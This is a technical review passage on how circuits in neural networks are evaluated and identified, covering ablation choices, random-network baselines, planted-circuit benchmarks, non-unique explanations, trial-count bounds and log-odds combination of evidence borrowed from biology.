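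Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit includes the mechanism that makes GPT-2 predict a name at all. Mean ablation supplies that tendency from outside the circuit, so it tests only the choice between names.

Later work has mostly managed this problem without solving it. Mueller and colleagues fixed the choices, which makes methods comparable but doesn't show which choices are right. Seth and colleagues built a software library that reports six checks, partly because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A researcher can then see when the checks disagree, but still has to decide which one fits the question.

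### Random circuits and untrained networks

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to what chance would produce. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, designed three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on single inputs, the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other about half of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the remaining network's scores should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
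- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

They applied the tests to six circuits, including two in networks compiled from human-written programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
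| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a year range | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores above or below the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored 2 above on half the inputs and 2 below on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences.

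The year-range and IOI circuits both failed tests of minimality. Removing about half of the edges from the year-range circuit left its faithfulness unchanged, and removing about 20% from the IOI circuit made little difference. Researchers had used these circuits as the reference for scoring automatic search methods, so a method that correctly left out a useless edge would have received a lower score.

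Shi and colleagues also found that the IOI and year-range circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges. This rules out pure luck, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. If 20 edges are essential and each has a 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit will contain all of them only about 12% of the time.

Another test compared the damage from ablating each circuit with that from ablating random edges. When the replacement values came from corrupt inputs, ablating the circuit for IOI or the year-range task did more damage than ablating the whole model. Patching the 26 IOI heads had likewise lowered the logit difference more than patching all 144 heads. The effect disappeared with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from removing it.

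An untrained network is another baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly weighted version of the language model BERT. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could partly predict this from the activations. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations. But a random network's activations still depend on the words in the sentence, so a probe can find real information in them even though the network has learned nothing.

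Circuit searches have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. Every network computes something, and a flexible search may find a few edges that account for much of that computation. The proposed safeguard is to run the same method on the same architecture with random weights and compare the results. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false findings and substantially reduced other effects. Resetting only one block, or using a partly trained version of the model, would help show where a result comes from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these comparisons as a minimum requirement, since a circuit that passes them may still be wrong.

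### Networks with known circuits

Nobody knows the right circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small, so researchers also test their methods on networks built to contain a known circuit. Tracr compiles a human-written program directly into a transformer's weights. InterpBench instead trains networks to implement a program, which makes their weights more natural. The training rewards a network when swapping a component's activation has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program, and it discourages components outside the intended circuit from affecting the output.

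Even for a Tracr program, which circuit counts as correct can depend on the ablation. One such program calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". Its attention head gets each token's position through an edge from the input. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing that edge's signal with its value from another input changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the true circuit, and three search methods that used values from other inputs as replacements missed it. After Miller and colleagues changed the reference circuit to match the replacement values and made all three methods work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

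InterpBench's evaluation keeps or ablates whole nodes, so a retained node can influence every later component, including through edges that the published circuit doesn't list. In one network, the published circuit has 30 edges, but reproducing its behaviour edge by edge takes 587. The same method could look very inaccurate when scored against one of these sets of edges and much more accurate against the other.

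Mueller and colleagues included a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which let them compare faithfulness with structural accuracy. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing scores about 0.5. The version of EAP-IG with the best average CMD scored 0.71. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78, although its circuits were much less faithful to the ordinary models. Exact patching of single edges scored 0.28, worse than guessing. This is one network and one circuit, but it shows that the method with the most faithful circuits need not be the best at ranking true edges above false ones.

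### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits has the higher faithfulness score. They used four published circuits from ordinary language models and ten from InterpBench. For each circuit, they made variants of the same size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with other components.

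In each pair, the better circuit was the one with better behaviour, not the one that shared more edges with the original. For most tasks, behaviour was scored as the share of 100 new prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the year-range task, it was the share of predicted years that were late enough. The faithfulness score was based on KL divergence from the full model on a separate set of 100 prompts. A pair counted as misranked if the circuit with worse behaviour had the higher faithfulness score.

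The table shows how often this happened when they compared variants with each other, and how often the higher-scoring circuit was worse by at least five percentage points.

| Ablation used for faithfulness | Ordinary models: misranked | Worse by 5+ points | InterpBench: misranked | Worse by 5+ points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from another input | 5.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 2.2% |
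| Zero | 32.1% | 21.0% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Large mistakes were rare when the replacement values came from another input. The same was true of comparisons with the planted InterpBench circuits, where at most 9.3% of pairs were misranked in any network and the average loss was always below 0.4 points. Zero ablation did far worse. In one network, it misranked 72% of the comparisons with the planted circuit, and the higher-scoring circuit matched 61 percentage points fewer of the full model's answers.

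However, the behavioural test favours ablation with values from other inputs, because Geng and colleagues always used those values when running the circuits on the new prompts, even when they had calculated faithfulness with zeros or averages. In the Tracr example, including the position edge would help a circuit under zero ablation but not in the behavioural test. Some of the misranking under mean and zero ablation therefore reflects a difference in what the two tests require of a circuit.

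The second experiment used circuits that search methods had actually found. It covered EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges, with 30 runs of each method per task. These are the rates for pairs of circuits from the same method in the ordinary models, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets:

| Search method | Values from another input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
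| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates are higher than for the edited circuits, but most of the losses are small. With 100 prompts, one percentage point is one prompt. EAP-IG's IOI circuits already matched the model on about 98% of answers, so many of these pairs were nearly tied, and sampling error alone could put some in the wrong order. Geng and colleagues also found 144 cases among 15,948 comparisons (0.9%) in which KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all gave the higher score to a circuit at least five points worse.

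They attribute this to context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replaced signals. To test this, they restored some of the outside signals to their normal values in 100 misranked pairs. Restoring the right signals corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single component.

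This shows that rankings can depend on a few outside signals, but 96% is probably an overestimate of how often distortion caused the error, because the search tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and needed only one to succeed. It would help to know how often the same search reverses pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it couldn't compute itself, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, so restoration can't replace the existing test.

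### From planted circuits to ordinary training

When replacement values came from another input, misranking among the circuits that search methods found was about twice as common in ordinary models (18.0%) as in InterpBench (8.7%). The tasks and models also differed, so training is not the only possible reason. For the edited circuits, the rate of large mistakes was 0.7% in both groups.

The search methods clearly did better on planted circuits. EAP-IG's circuits matched, on average, at least 99.7% of the full model's answers in each of the ten InterpBench networks, but only 34.5% on the Python documentation task. The published circuit for that task matched only 34%, so even the reference circuit in an ordinary model can be a poor guide to the correct circuit.

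Planted circuits probably also lack much of the redundancy that makes ordinary networks hard to map. InterpBench's training discourages contributions from components outside the circuit, like those that backup heads make in GPT-2, and in most compiled networks noising and denoising give identical scores. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will work on ordinary networks.

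### Predicting something new

The strongest test of a circuit is whether it predicts the result of an input or intervention that wasn't used to find it. Circuits have a mixed record on new kinds of input. Rai and colleagues used EAP to find IOI circuits with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges. The circuit found from ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of −0.41 on sentences with filler added and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But it scored only 0.07 even on ordinary two-person sentences, where the circuit found from the filler sentences scored 0.33. EAP had evidently found a poor circuit, so the failures are weak evidence that GPT-2 uses different mechanisms for different kinds of sentences. In their larger comparison with EAP-IG, described earlier, most pairs of circuits transferred in only one direction.

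Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a more specific hypothesis. In a second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues write a small program that might describe how the model does a task. They match one of the program's variables to part of the model's activations, then replace that part with its value from another input. They use the program to predict what the model should now answer.

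For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer is the second of four choices labelled A to D in one question, and the fourth of four labelled K to N in another. Copying the model's representation of the position from the second question into the first should make it answer D, while copying its representation of the letter should make it answer N. With directions found by DAS, the position predictions were right 77–78% of the time on average across layers in three models, and 91–100% at the best layer.

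The same approach worked less well for addition. The hypothesis was that the model carries a one, as people learn to do at school. Since 11 + 71 needs no carry, swapping its carry value into 17 + 75 should change the answer from 92 to 82. In Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, swaps using DAS gave the right answer 54–56% of the time on average across layers, and 65–69% at the best layer. A swap that changed nothing would be right about a quarter of the time, so the directions had some of the intended effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it in a form that the method can't isolate. The first possibility fits the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition, which had no separate carrying step.

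Success with DAS on new examples shows reliable control over the answer, but the experiments with planted pathways showed that this control can run through a route the network doesn't normally use. The benchmark also swaps one variable at a time, so even a perfect score would leave most of a circuit's edges untested.

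## Whether the evidence can single out one circuit

Collecting more data reduces noise, which accounts for at least some of the bootstrap instability described earlier. Identifiability is about what would remain undecided with unlimited data. A mechanism is identifiable from a given kind of data if no other mechanism would produce the same data. If $P_m$ is the distribution of results that mechanism $m$ produces, this means that for every alternative $m'$

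$$m \neq m' \;\Rightarrow\; P_m \neq P_{m'}$$

The network of units A, B and C failed this test for recordings because two different circuits gave identical values. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with noise. Two units in its network are never recorded, and the recordings of the others depend only on the product of the two hidden units' reliabilities (0 means random and 1 means perfect). Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore produce the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. Longer recordings would determine the product but never the two individual reliabilities. Setting one hidden unit to a chosen value distinguishes between the two possibilities.

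Researchers can record and overwrite anything in an artificial network, so lack of access seldom limits them. But even when they know everything about a network, many candidate circuits still meet their criteria for a good one.

### Every circuit in a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the evidence could single out one circuit, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. This gives 18 connections and at most 262,144 possible sets of connections.

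They ran each candidate circuit with everything else removed and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for interpretations, which label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate such as AND or OR. A label had to fit the neuron's activations, given the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

One neuron can fit several labels because the researcher chooses where to draw the line between 0 and 1. Take a neuron that adds its two inputs:

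| Inputs | Activation | Line at 0.5 | Line at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Label | | OR | AND |

The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they patched those neurons with their values from another input and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted for every pair of inputs. With only two candidate formulas, they found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each formula. In another XOR network, they tried all 56 formulas up to a certain depth, and four matched perfectly. That network also had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations.

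Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from formulas. The first pair of figures is an undercount because the larger study skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

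### Would stricter criteria help?

Some of these explanations hardly differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and in half of them the first two neurons are NAND (0 only when both inputs are 1) and NOR (1 only when both inputs are 0). No input makes NAND 0 and NOR 1 at the same time. A later neuron can therefore be labelled either "OR of the two" or "copy of the first", since these labels give different outputs only for that combination. If interpretations that assign the same values on every input count as one, only six of the 24 remain. An intervention that forced NAND to 0 and NOR to 1 could also rule out some of the labels.

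The count of circuits is generous too, because it includes circuits with useless connections. The network with two redundant units and a useless third shows how much stricter criteria can help. Its three units have eight possible subsets:

| Criteria | Subsets that pass |
|---|---|
| Faithful | 6 |
| Faithful and complete | 2 |
| Faithful, complete and minimal | 1 ($h_1$ and $h_2$) |

Nobody has shown that the same criteria would leave one circuit in the XOR networks. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the sparsest explanation is enough, because it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation over one extra node. They think a more promising criterion is that an explanation must account for the whole network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out, but they did not test this. Interventions alone don't guarantee a single answer, since all four formulas passed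 an intervention test.

They also question whether a unique explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but finding out which algorithm the network runs requires a way to choose between explanations.

### Two accounts of how a network combines permutations

Researchers ran into this difficulty with a network that was supposed to be easy to understand. Its task is to combine two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. There are 120 such permutations and so 14,400 pairs. The network turns each permutation into a list of numbers, adds the two lists, applies a ReLU to each sum, and converts the results into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same setup, trains on 40% of the pairs and tests on the other 8,640, so memorising the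 training pairs isn't enough to do well on the test.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix $\rho$ of zeros and ones, and multiplying two such matrices combines the permutations. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for $x$ and $y$ and then scores each possible answer $z$ by

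$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal. For these matrices the trace counts the objects left in place. The right answer undoes the combined permutation exactly and scores 5, while a wrong answer scores at most 3. (The networks mostly use other versions of the matrices, but the principle is the same.)

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They concluded that the neurons detect cosets. A typical coset here is the set of all permutations that put a particular object in a particular position.

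In their example, a neuron tests whether the combined permutation puts object 5 in position 1. Suppose $y$, which acts first, moves object 5 to position $k$, and $x$ moves whatever is in position $m$ to position 1. Object 5 ends up in position 1 exactly when $k = m$. The neuron receives $6 - 2m$ from $x$ and $2k - 6$ from $y$. These add up to $2(k - m)$, which is zero exactly when $k = m$. The ReLU also turns negative inputs into zero, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the cases where $k$ is less than $m$.

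The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's scores, because counting the objects that $xy$ and $z$ put in the same position gives the same number as the trace. Stander and colleagues therefore point to other evidence. Reversing the sign of one of the two permutations' contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it unchanged. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which would make the partner neuron unnecessary, kept accuracy perfect and lowered the loss. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this last result.

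Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, think both teams had found something real. Each neuron's values do come from a single type of matrix, and they are also constant on cosets. But neither account explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that a group of 25 neurons, one for each combination of object and position, shares a single list of values $a$. In the example above the list is 4, 2, 0, −2, −4. Each neuron lowers the score of every answer that puts its object in its position. Leaving out constants, the score of answer $z$ is

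$$-\sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{m_j} - a_{k_j}\big)$$

where $k_j$ is the position to which $y$ moves object $j$, and $m_j$ is the position from which $x$ would move an object to where $z$ puts $j$. For the right answer, $m_j$ and $k_j$ are equal for every object, so the score is 0. For a wrong answer, some of the five differences are not zero. But the differences always add up to zero, because $m_j$ and $k_j$ both run through all five positions, so at least one of them is positive and the score is negative.

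This account also explains why, in the earlier results, the networks learned one type of matrix far more often than another of the same size. A full set takes 25 neurons for the common type and 100 for the rare one.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to prove that the networks are accurate. Their programs work as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
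2. Calculate the smallest margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most that the real network's differences from the idealised version could reduce that margin.
4. Count the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

If the margin for a pair of inputs is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 2, the real network must be right on that pair. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof fails for that pair, though the network may still be right. Checking every pair would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it makes the proof faster than that. The new account does this because the idealised score depends only on how $z$ differs from $xy$, so one pair of inputs can represent all 14,400.

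They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects:

| Basis of the proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average of two extremes. The new account guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks, with at least 95% for 45 networks, and nothing for the rest. Many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the account. In some, the neurons in a group didn't share one list of values, and in others, neurons were missing for some of the combinations.

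These programs can never overstate a network's accuracy, even when the explanation is wrong, so a guarantee near 100% is strong evidence for an explanation. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against one. The coset account specifies when a neuron's input should be zero but not what its other values should be, so the program had to use worst-case assumptions for them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They report no useful guarantee from the matrix account either, and object that it doesn't explain how the ReLUs would carry out the multiplication.

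For about half the networks, the proofs show that the new account captures enough to explain their accuracy. They don't show that it is the only account that could, since any description that leads to the same idealised network would have the same guarantee. The method would also need to change for larger models, because a program could check the guarantee against every possible input for these networks but can't for a language model.

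The interventions were less decisive than they had seemed. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results went in the same direction as before. An intervention can refute an account by contradicting its prediction, but a result that matches the prediction supports the account only to the extent that rival accounts predict something else.

### Many circuits or many mechanisms?

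In larger networks, researchers can't list every candidate, so they compare the circuits their searches return. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose copying experiments came up earlier, found that circuits with different edges did the same thing. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that circuits from equally defensible analyses did different things.

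Mahale asked whether a company could use a circuit as evidence in the technical documents that the EU's AI Act requires. He searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software. The combinations varied in search method, type of ablation, corrupt inputs, output measure, size threshold, wording and random seed. Fewer than half, 7,561, produced a circuit.

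| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | How common the tokens are, and the sample | Seven choices of analysis |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561, of which 3,218 were distinct |
| Overlap | Averages of 0.37 to 0.79 | Median of 0.04 |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80% of the model's, except in the smallest model | From about 51% to 95%, rising with size |
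| Test of equivalence | Whether edges found on one kind of input help on others | Whether two circuits are right on the same sentences |

Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that all five input conditions shared, then added edges found in only one condition. Depending on the model, the added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on the condition they came from. If these edges had carried out a computation specific to rare or common tokens, they should have helped much less on the other conditions. The test could have missed an advantage on the original condition of less than about one to three percentage points.

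Mahale recorded which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits gave the same result, both right or both wrong, on 60% of sentences, but most of that agreement could be coincidence. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The average was 0.015, and Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable.

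This reading is too strong, because many of the circuits barely do the task. A third of them have only ten edges, and circuits of that size are right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Poor circuits can disagree without revealing anything about how the model works. Kappa is also hard to interpret for good circuits. If two circuits each fail on 5 sentences out of 100, and never on the same one, they agree on 90 sentences but kappa is about −0.05. They may use different mechanisms, or they may share one and fail on different borderline cases.

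Differences in size also explain part of the low overlap. A circuit with ten edges and one with 10,000 can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. In a separate test, Mahale classified each circuit by whether it was mostly in the early, middle or late layers. To control for size, he compared only circuits of the same size, and 27% of pairs still differed. Random circuits of the same sizes differed in 38% of pairs, so the searches did better than chance, but two analysts could easily report different locations for the same behaviour.

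The two studies are compatible because they worked under different conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and required their circuits to work, and under those conditions different edges were poor evidence of different mechanisms. Mahale varied the method and accepted circuits that performed badly. To compare the results directly, researchers could take only the accurate circuits from Mahale's set and test whether edges from one circuit improve another.

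### How many trials a claim needs

Even when data can settle a question, doing so may take an impractical number of trials. He and colleagues worked out the minimum number needed for claims about circuits. They began with 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Each network had six hidden units and learned to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

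To find each network's circuit, they patched sets of hidden units with values from another sequence. A set passed if the output then followed the patched values more than 90% of the time. The smallest set that passed had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one, so perfect accuracy didn't determine the size of the circuit.

They did the same for IOI in GPT-2 small and five models that differed from one another only in their random training seed. In each model they took the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of sentences. GPT-2 small needed three heads and the other five needed two. Each model had only one smallest set among its 14 heads, whereas Méloux and colleagues didn't find a unique answer. But the criterion here is narrower. It covers only which heads can switch the answer at the last token while the rest of the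 model runs normally, so three heads can be enough even though the published circuit has 26. The result also depends on the 90% threshold. At 95%, some of the five similar models needed two heads and others needed three.

With ordinary sampling, a researcher has to estimate whether a set of heads passes the threshold. The expected number of trials needed to confirm a true claim is at least

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

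where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of confirming a false claim, and $D$ is the information that an average trial gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If $D$ is zero, the claim isn't identifiable from that kind of experiment, and no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues give the example of two networks, one with loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities at the moment of response. Input–output tests at that moment can't distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

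If a set of heads succeeds with probability $\tau + \Delta$ and the threshold is $\tau$, then for small gaps $D$ is approximately $\Delta^2 / 2\tau(1-\tau)$, so the number of trials needed grows as the inverse square of the gap. With a threshold of 90% and $\alpha$ at 5%, a set that succeeds 92% of the time needs at least about 1,350 trials, and one that succeeds 91% of the time needs about 5,400. The procedure that He and colleagues used took 3.5 to 19 times the minimum. A circuit's size does not indicate how far its success rate is from the threshold. During one network's training, the smallest set that met the threshold changed from four units to three when a single set crossed 90%, while the network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

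Skipping this calculation leads to errors because a search compares many sets, and one may pass by chance. Researchers who take the best estimate from 100 pairs of sentences have a 38% chance of accepting a claim that is false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 pairs, the chance is still 16%.

He and colleagues then tested claims of this type in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They searched for promising sets of heads, estimated how often each set succeeded in a pilot, and used the estimates to choose the claims and predict how many trials each would need. They registered the claims and predictions before running the final trials. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size was enough. Such a claim needs only one successful set, and testing it took between 32 and about 45,000 trials. Showing that no smaller set is enough is more demanding, because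 every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 trials, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. They established the exact size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. One model needed two heads to recall a country's capital, while both a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed three.

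## Combining sources by probability

When several kinds of evidence concern the same edge, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each one. Probability theory has a standard rule for this, and biologists have long used it to map networks from noisy data. Researchers studying neural networks have mostly used simpler methods, such as averaging scores and counting how often an edge appears.

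### The log-odds rule

The rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule also uses a likelihood ratio for each source, the probability of the source's result if the edge belongs to the circuit divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. For example, if a method selects half of the edges in the circuit and 5% of the other edges, the ratio for a selected edge is 0.5/0.05, or 10.

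Let $E$ mean that the edge belongs to the circuit, $\bar{E}$ that it doesn't, and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the results from $n$ sources. Then

$$\log\frac{P(E \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(\bar{E} \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \log\frac{P(E)}{P(\bar{E})} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(d_i \mid E)}{P(d_i \mid \bar{E})}$$

The left side is the edge's posterior log-odds, or its log-odds given all the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before any evidence, and each source adds its own log-likelihood ratio. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem if the sources err independently.

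With logarithms to base 10, the sum is easy to do by hand. A prior of 1% is about −2, and three sources that each favour the edge tenfold add 1 each. The total is +1, which means odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. If all three repeat one error, they count as a single source, and the total is −1, which means odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%.

The same calculation works with counts. Suppose 320 of a network's 32,000 edges belong to the circuit, and each of three methods selects half of the true edges and 5% of the others:

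| Edges selected by | True edges | Other edges | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 160 | 1,584 | 9% |
| Two independent methods | 80 | 79 | 50% |
| Three independent methods | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Three methods that select the same edges | 160 | 1,584 | 9% |

Requiring all three independent methods to agree gives a reliable list, but the list includes only 40 of the 320 true edges. The log-odds rule doesn't require agreement. It counts a method's failure to select an edge as evidence against that edge, with a likelihood ratio here of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53. An edge selected by two methods and missed by the third therefore has about a 35% probability of being true. The rule also gives better sources more weight than a simple vote would, so one source with a likelihood ratio of 100 counts as much as two independent sources with ratios of 10 each.

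All the sources must also bear on the same question, but activation-based scores and intervention effects bear on different ones, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues.

### Precedents in biology

The rule became well regarded largely through its use in mapping which proteins work together in a cell. *A Bayesian Networks Approach for Predicting Protein-Protein Interactions from Genomic Data* (Jansen, Yu and colleagues, 2003) applied it to yeast, whose roughly 6,000 proteins make about 18 million possible pairs. The paper combined weak clues, such as whether the genes for two proteins are active under the same conditions and whether the cell needs both proteins to survive.

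To estimate the likelihood ratios, they needed pairs with known answers. They took 8,250 positive pairs from a hand-curated catalogue of protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that work as a unit. For negative pairs, they used proteins from different compartments of the cell. Each clue's likelihood ratio was the share of positive pairs that had it divided by the share of negative pairs that had it. These negatives may have made the task look easier than it is, since proteins in different compartments are probably easier to rule out than proteins that share a compartment but don't work together.

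Jansen and colleagues estimated that a pair needed a combined ratio of about 600 to have an even chance of being in the same complex. No single clue or experiment reached that level, but several together could. For example, independent clues with ratios of 10, 10 and 6 have a combined ratio of 600. Combining the clues put 9,897 pairs above the threshold and recovered about 27% of the known positives. Combining four large experiments that had looked for interactions directly put only 163 pairs above it. The rule also found more of the known pairs than a simple vote among the clues did, at a similar false positive rate.

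A follow-up study, *Assessing the limits of genomic data integration for predicting protein networks* (2005), tested whether the clues were independent enough and found little dependence between them. When three more clues were added to the original four, the share of known pairs found rose by at most three percentage points. As a control, the study added eight nearly identical sets of gene-activity data as if they were eight separate clues. The simple rule then did significantly worse than a version designed to tolerate dependence, because it counted nearly the same evidence eight times.

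Researchers can't always check independence this way. *Global protein interactome exploration through mining genome-scale data in Arabidopsis thaliana* used the same rule on a plant and acknowledged that its sources could not be shown to be independent.

The other well-known precedent combines methods instead of kinds of data, and it doesn't use probabilities. Marbach, Costello and colleagues (2012), in *Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference*, compared 35 methods for working out which genes regulate which others. The comparison was part of DREAM5, a public challenge in which teams inferred networks from measurements of gene activity without knowing which genes they were looking at. The known answers came from three places:

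- For the bacterium *E. coli*, a curated database of interactions that experiments had confirmed.
- For yeast, data on where regulatory proteins bind to DNA, supported by binding sites that evolution has preserved.
- For a simulated network, the network itself.

Marbach and colleagues built a consensus by averaging each interaction's rank across the methods. It came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast. No single method did well on all three, so the consensus had by far the best overall score. It performed better when the methods were more diverse, and it still performed well when up to about 20% of them were poor. The researchers tested 53 newly predicted interactions in *E. coli* and found support for 23 (43%), close to their estimated precision of about 50% for the network.

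Diversity helps because different methods make different mistakes. Correlation methods, for example, were better at recovering loops in which one gene regulates another both directly and through a third, while regression methods were better at recovering simple chains. But a consensus can't correct a mistake that every method makes. *Assessment of Network Inference Methods* examined another DREAM challenge, which used five networks of 100 genes. Depending on the network, 56–86% of the true interactions that every entry missed were impossible to infer from the data.

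### Averaging scores and filtering edges

The nearest equivalent for neural networks is the 2025 shared task that Arad and colleagues reported on. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined EAP with two versions of EAP-IG, one that changes the model's input in steps and one that changes internal activations. They tried giving each edge the average, the highest or the lowest of its three scores. The choice can change the ranking:

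| | Three scores | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Edge 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Taking the highest score for each edge is like keeping every edge that at least one method selects, and taking the lowest is like keeping only the edges that all the methods select. Averaging the scores worked best.

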